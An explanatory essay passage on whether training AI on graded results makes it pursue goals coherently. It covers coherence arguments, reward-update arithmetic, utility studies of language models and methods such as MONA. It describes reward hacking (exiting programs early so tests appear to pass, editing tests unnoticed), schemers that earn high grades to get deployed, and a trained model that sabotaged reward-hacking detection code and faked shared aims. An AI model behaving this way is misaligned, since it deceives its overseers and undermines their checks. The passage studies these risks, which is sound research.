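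In a 2026 comment on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Yudkowsky used this difference to answer Shah. He returned to the fruit-swapper and asked readers to imagine an AI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical grade called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high grades. He argued that almost any version that grades later outcomes gives lower grades to paths that run in circles. He thinks evolution also penalized circular behavior in animals, so most of them behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. Shah's construction allows a system to have an infinitely strong preference for histories full of circular trades, but Yudkowsky expects training to remove any such preference. He cited the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a case where this had happened.

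One reply divides the argument for danger into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, which still needs a reason. The second is that a competent enough agent that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things, such as gathering resources. The argument needs both claims, because a desire to reject all planning and act at random from moment to moment is harmless however competently an agent satisfies it.

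The person who replied accepted that Yudkowsky's comment gives a good reason for part one, but objected that his earlier writing had tended to assume it without argument. Developers already use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for instance by running a model's code against tests. The person who replied also strongly expects powerful future systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. No theorem rules out a powerful system that cares substantially about other things, so someone might still find a way to build one.

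The discussion then turned to what "coherence arguments" means. One participant said the term has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's new one. The reply's author answered that the comment combines a forecast that developers will keep training systems on long tasks graded by results with a claim that agents good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. In the author's view, only the claim about agents has usually been called a coherence argument.

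The two halves of the argument need different kinds of evidence. We can calculate how much an agent loses by trading in circles. Predicting what developers will reward requires evidence about the developers, and that prediction would change if they trained their systems differently.

Shah himself had moved some way towards Yudkowsky's conclusion. When he wrote the article, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would be enough to produce highly capable AI. He later thought this more likely, which made him think powerful systems were more likely to pursue goals. But it still wasn't clear to him that this kind of training leads to systems that pursue goals.

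### When a circular path earns a lower grade

Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. Suppose a delivery robot can drive straight to a customer in three minutes, or circle the block first and take six. It circles with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training adjusts. Under a simple and standard rule, the average change in θ after an episode is

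η · p(1 − p) · (G_circle − G_straight),

where the two Gs are the grades for the two routes and η sets the size of the adjustments.

Suppose η is 1, the robot starts by circling half the time, and it earns one point for a delivery, minus a tenth of a point for each minute. Circling then earns 0.4 and driving straight earns 0.7, so the average change is 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.075, and the chance of circling falls from 50 to about 48 per cent. After a hundred such updates it is about 4 per cent, without anyone having to notice the circling or offer the robot a trade.

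But the result depends on what the developer grades.

| What the grade records | Driving straight | Circling first | Effect on circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery by this evening | 1 | 1 | None |
| Delivery, minus 0.1 a minute | 0.7 | 0.4 | Less of it |
| Delivery within five minutes | 1 | 0 | Less of it |
| Battery charge left afterwards | 94% | 88% | Less of it |
| Number of circuits completed | 0 | 1 | More of it |

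The same is true of the fruit-swapper. If the developer grades only the fruit it holds at the end, the three swaps that bring it back to its apple don't lower its score. If the grade also counts cents, it scores lower because it finishes with seven cents instead of ten.

Most training limits time or steps, so Yudkowsky is probably right that a system trained on graded deliveries won't keep an overwhelming preference for circling. A weaker preference can survive, because a robot that circles only when it has time to spare before its deadline loses no points.

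The factor p(1 − p) also limits training. It is close to zero when the robot almost always or almost never circles, because training can't compare a route with one the robot never tries. The same limit applies to cheating. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, posted in December 2025, suggests that many current models finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have raised their grades, because they never tried them.

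Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require training to give an agent a ranking of everything. In an earlier discussion, he imagined an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that removes many small losses like this could make an agent consistent in the situations it grades without giving the agent a single ranking of everything.

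Grading an agent on its result can also leave it quite free in how it gets there. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often grade only the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much the written steps affected the answer, and whether a checker could reach a clear answer from those steps. They conclude that training on answers guarantees neither.

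### Agents with the same score and different aims

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by giving it a point for every test its program passes. Three agents with different motives could earn the same score.

| What drives the agent | All the tests are sound | One test wrongly rejects correct code | There are no tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the program to work | Passes them all | Fails that test | Checks the program in other ways |
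| It wants a high grade | Passes them all | Writes faulty code that passes | Makes an effort only if it expects a grade |
| It has a habit of editing until every test passes | Passes them all | Writes faulty code that passes | Stops after its first draft |

As long as the tests are sound, all three agents write the same programs and get the same grades. The training update depends on what an agent did and how well that scored, so it strengthens whatever led each agent to the passing code. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that motives which produce nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results once the system is in use.

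Another agent might want something beyond training, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the distant future. It would earn high grades so that its developers would deploy it, since it could then work towards that goal. People who study this possibility call such an agent a schemer.

Faulty tests break the tie between an agent that wants working programs and one that wants high grades, in favour of the second. If two tests in a hundred are wrong, the first agent scores 98 and the second scores 100. Training then favours wanting high grades, or a habit that happens to earn them, over wanting working programs, which is what the developer intended the grades to measure.

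*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes what might favour one motive over another when both score equally well in training. A general motive, such as wanting high grades, may take up less of a network than a long list of habits. Schemers are favoured because many different long-term aims would each give an agent a reason to earn high grades. Habits are favoured for their speed, since an agent that acts on habit doesn't have to work out how its current task serves a long-term aim.

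An agent may have no habit that fits an unfamiliar task, even if it knows what would earn a high grade. So training on many unfamiliar tasks strengthens motives that apply to any task. But if a developer uses only a handful of grading methods, an agent could earn the highest possible grades with one narrow motive for each method. Some of these motives could be rules about its own conduct, such as never cheating when a certain warning appears.

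What a language model learns before reinforcement learning also matters. It first learns to predict a vast amount of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this teaches it to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the agent that passes every test might resemble a conscientious programmer in a story more than a machine that pursues points.

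Nobody knows how much weight to give each of these considerations. Together they make it plausible that training on varied tasks produces fairly general motives, but those could be a wish to do the job well, a wish for high grades or a hidden long-term aim.

### Consistent answers and what they motivate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences about the world. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They put each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and then fitted utilities to the answers. If outcome x has average utility μ_x and variance σ_x², the fitted probability that a model chooses x over y is

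Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ turns the gap between the two into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50 per cent, and a gap of one standard deviation gives 84 per cent.

Larger models fitted this description better. For the largest models, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1 per cent chance of running in a circle, compared with 25 per cent for a model that answered at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

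Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose as though one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones. But larger models were more averse to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with size. If greater consistency by itself produced a preference for power, Mazeika and colleagues should have found a stronger one in the larger, more consistent models.

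A program that always chose the alphabetically first description would be just as consistent. The museum question makes such a trivial explanation less likely for the large models, but naming a painting is very different from working to save it. The study also does not separate the effect of training on results from the effect of size. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models come to share similar preferences because they learn from much the same text.

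*AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* examines choices among real tasks, noting that *Utility Engineering* mainly tested stated preferences, meaning what a model says it would choose. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences motivate any work. They first repeated the *Utility Engineering* method with seven models and again found consistent rankings. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used to fit them.

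The researchers then had the models write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations as competition entries. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes high in the model's ranking and sometimes low. A panel of other models compared the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

| What Zhou and Ackerman compared | How often the first entry won |
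|---|---|
| A favoured outcome against a disfavoured one | 51% |
| A plea to make a strong effort against no plea | 77% |
| A harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

With ties excluded, no difference would give 50 per cent, so the 51 per cent for favoured outcomes could easily be chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could write better when asked, so they could have put in more effort. They also wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the sponsor altogether.

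The models may not have believed that any sponsor existed. Zhou and Ackerman also chose harmful causes, and the models may have written worse for these out of a habit that their developers had trained into them. Still, the experiment shows that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working for the ones at the top, and a money pump can test only the ranking.

Models are less consistent when they estimate what someone else wants. If a model thinks a customer would pay $60 for a lamp and $45 for a chair, it should also think the customer would pay $15 to swap the chair for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested judgements like these in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A shopping agent that relied on such estimates could waste its customer's money the way a money pump does,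 even if its own preferences were consistent.

### Random errors and steady aims

Training might make a system pursue the wrong result consistently, or it might leave a system that fails in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Two hypothetical robots are supposed to stop on a line. One always stops three metres past it. The other stops three metres past it half the time and three metres short the rest. Both have an average squared error of 9. The first robot's error is all bias because it never varies, while the second's is all variance because its average position is on the line.

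The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety, and they usually ran each at least 30 times. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share from variance stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

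Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

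That conclusion needs care, because the measure is the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 1, variance's share doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, although both have fallen. Averaging several answers also reduced variance, and a system that could check and correct its own work might do something similar. Variance doesn't rule out a steady aim either, since a chess player who blunders differently in every game may still want to win them all.

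The tasks also had clear right answers, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and worry that in such cases consistent error would come to dominate as models improved. Their results are evidence that models often use poor means, but weaker evidence about what models would pursue with better ones.

### What spreads from a learned cheat

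A model that finds a way to get a high grade without doing the task is reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when this works. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. Then they trained it on coding tasks where those cheats worked, of the kind Anthropic used for its real models.

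The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. But it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat conversations made it behave well in chats but not in all its work as an agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this as an example of a motive that applies only in some contexts.

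Training on results had therefore changed much more than how the model passed tests, but it hadn't given the model one consistent aim. Another of the experiments shows that the grades alone didn't determine the change. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat and got high grades for it, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Grades for the same kind of conduct had led to different behaviour in other situations, depending on what the model took that conduct to mean.

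Preventing cheating in training might not be enough either. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes discusses lying and cheating by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. He says o3 might have learned this by cheating successfully in training, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. Even if cheating was impossible in training, the training could have pushed o3 towards getting results by any means, leading it to cheat once people used it. This is a conjecture about how training on graded results could create outcome-seeking even if every grade was correct.

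Researchers test for outcome-seeking directly by changing a task and checking whether the agent still pursues the same result. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* combines such changes with tasks that have several goals and a search for traces of those goals inside the model. That search could help distinguish agents that behave alike. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If so, researchers may never be able to test part one of the argument cleanly, though developers could still learn which results a particular model pursues and in which situations.

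### Grading the path as well as the result

Developers can also grade an agent's conduct. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) considers agents that make phone calls for people. These agents should call only during business hours and shouldn't keep ringing someone who doesn't answer, but breaking these rules often makes them look more successful. Grading only the result can't capture such rules, so Li and Shi propose penalising violations along the way as well as rewarding the outcome.

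Whether the penalty stops the agent from calling depends on its size. Suppose each call has a 40 per cent chance of getting an answer, and an answer earns one point. Another call is worth 0.4 points on average, so the agent will keep calling if the penalty is 0.2 and stop if it is 0.5. If the chance of an answer rises to 60 per cent, the agent has a reason to start again even with the 0.5 penalty. Like the trader's fine for each false report, the penalty deters the conduct only while it exceeds the expected gain. An agent that stops calling may have learned to leave people alone, or only to avoid the penalty.

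A method called MONA instead changes which results count towards each step. Farquhar and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that included Shah, described it in 2025. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for everything that follows:

credit for step t = r_t + r_(t+1) + r_(t+2) + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t. Under MONA, the agent gets credit only for the immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be:

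credit for step t = r_t + approval_t.

In one MONA experiment, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and it scored well if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, because these raised its reward at the second step. MONA removed this incentive, because easy tests would earn less approval at the first step and the second step's reward did not count toward the first.

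Under MONA, the overseer can approve a step because it expects a good outcome, but the agent gets no reward for results the overseer didn't foresee. That removes the incentive to learn surprising multi-step plans, including some good ones, though an agent can still cheat within a single step. A MONA agent could use its compute with perfect efficiency at every step, so the method is a practical example of training an agent to avoid waste without training it to pursue distant results. The agent might still have distant aims that it picked up from its training text.

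OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, combines rules of conduct with concern for results. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI expects more capable models to need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, so it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

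A model that followed the document would care about some outcomes, such as preventing harm, but would accept limits on how it pursued them. Whether training produces such a model depends partly on whether the grades agree with the document. If a developer tells a coding agent not to alter its tests, but the agent gets a higher grade whenever it alters them unnoticed, each such episode makes it more likely to disobey.
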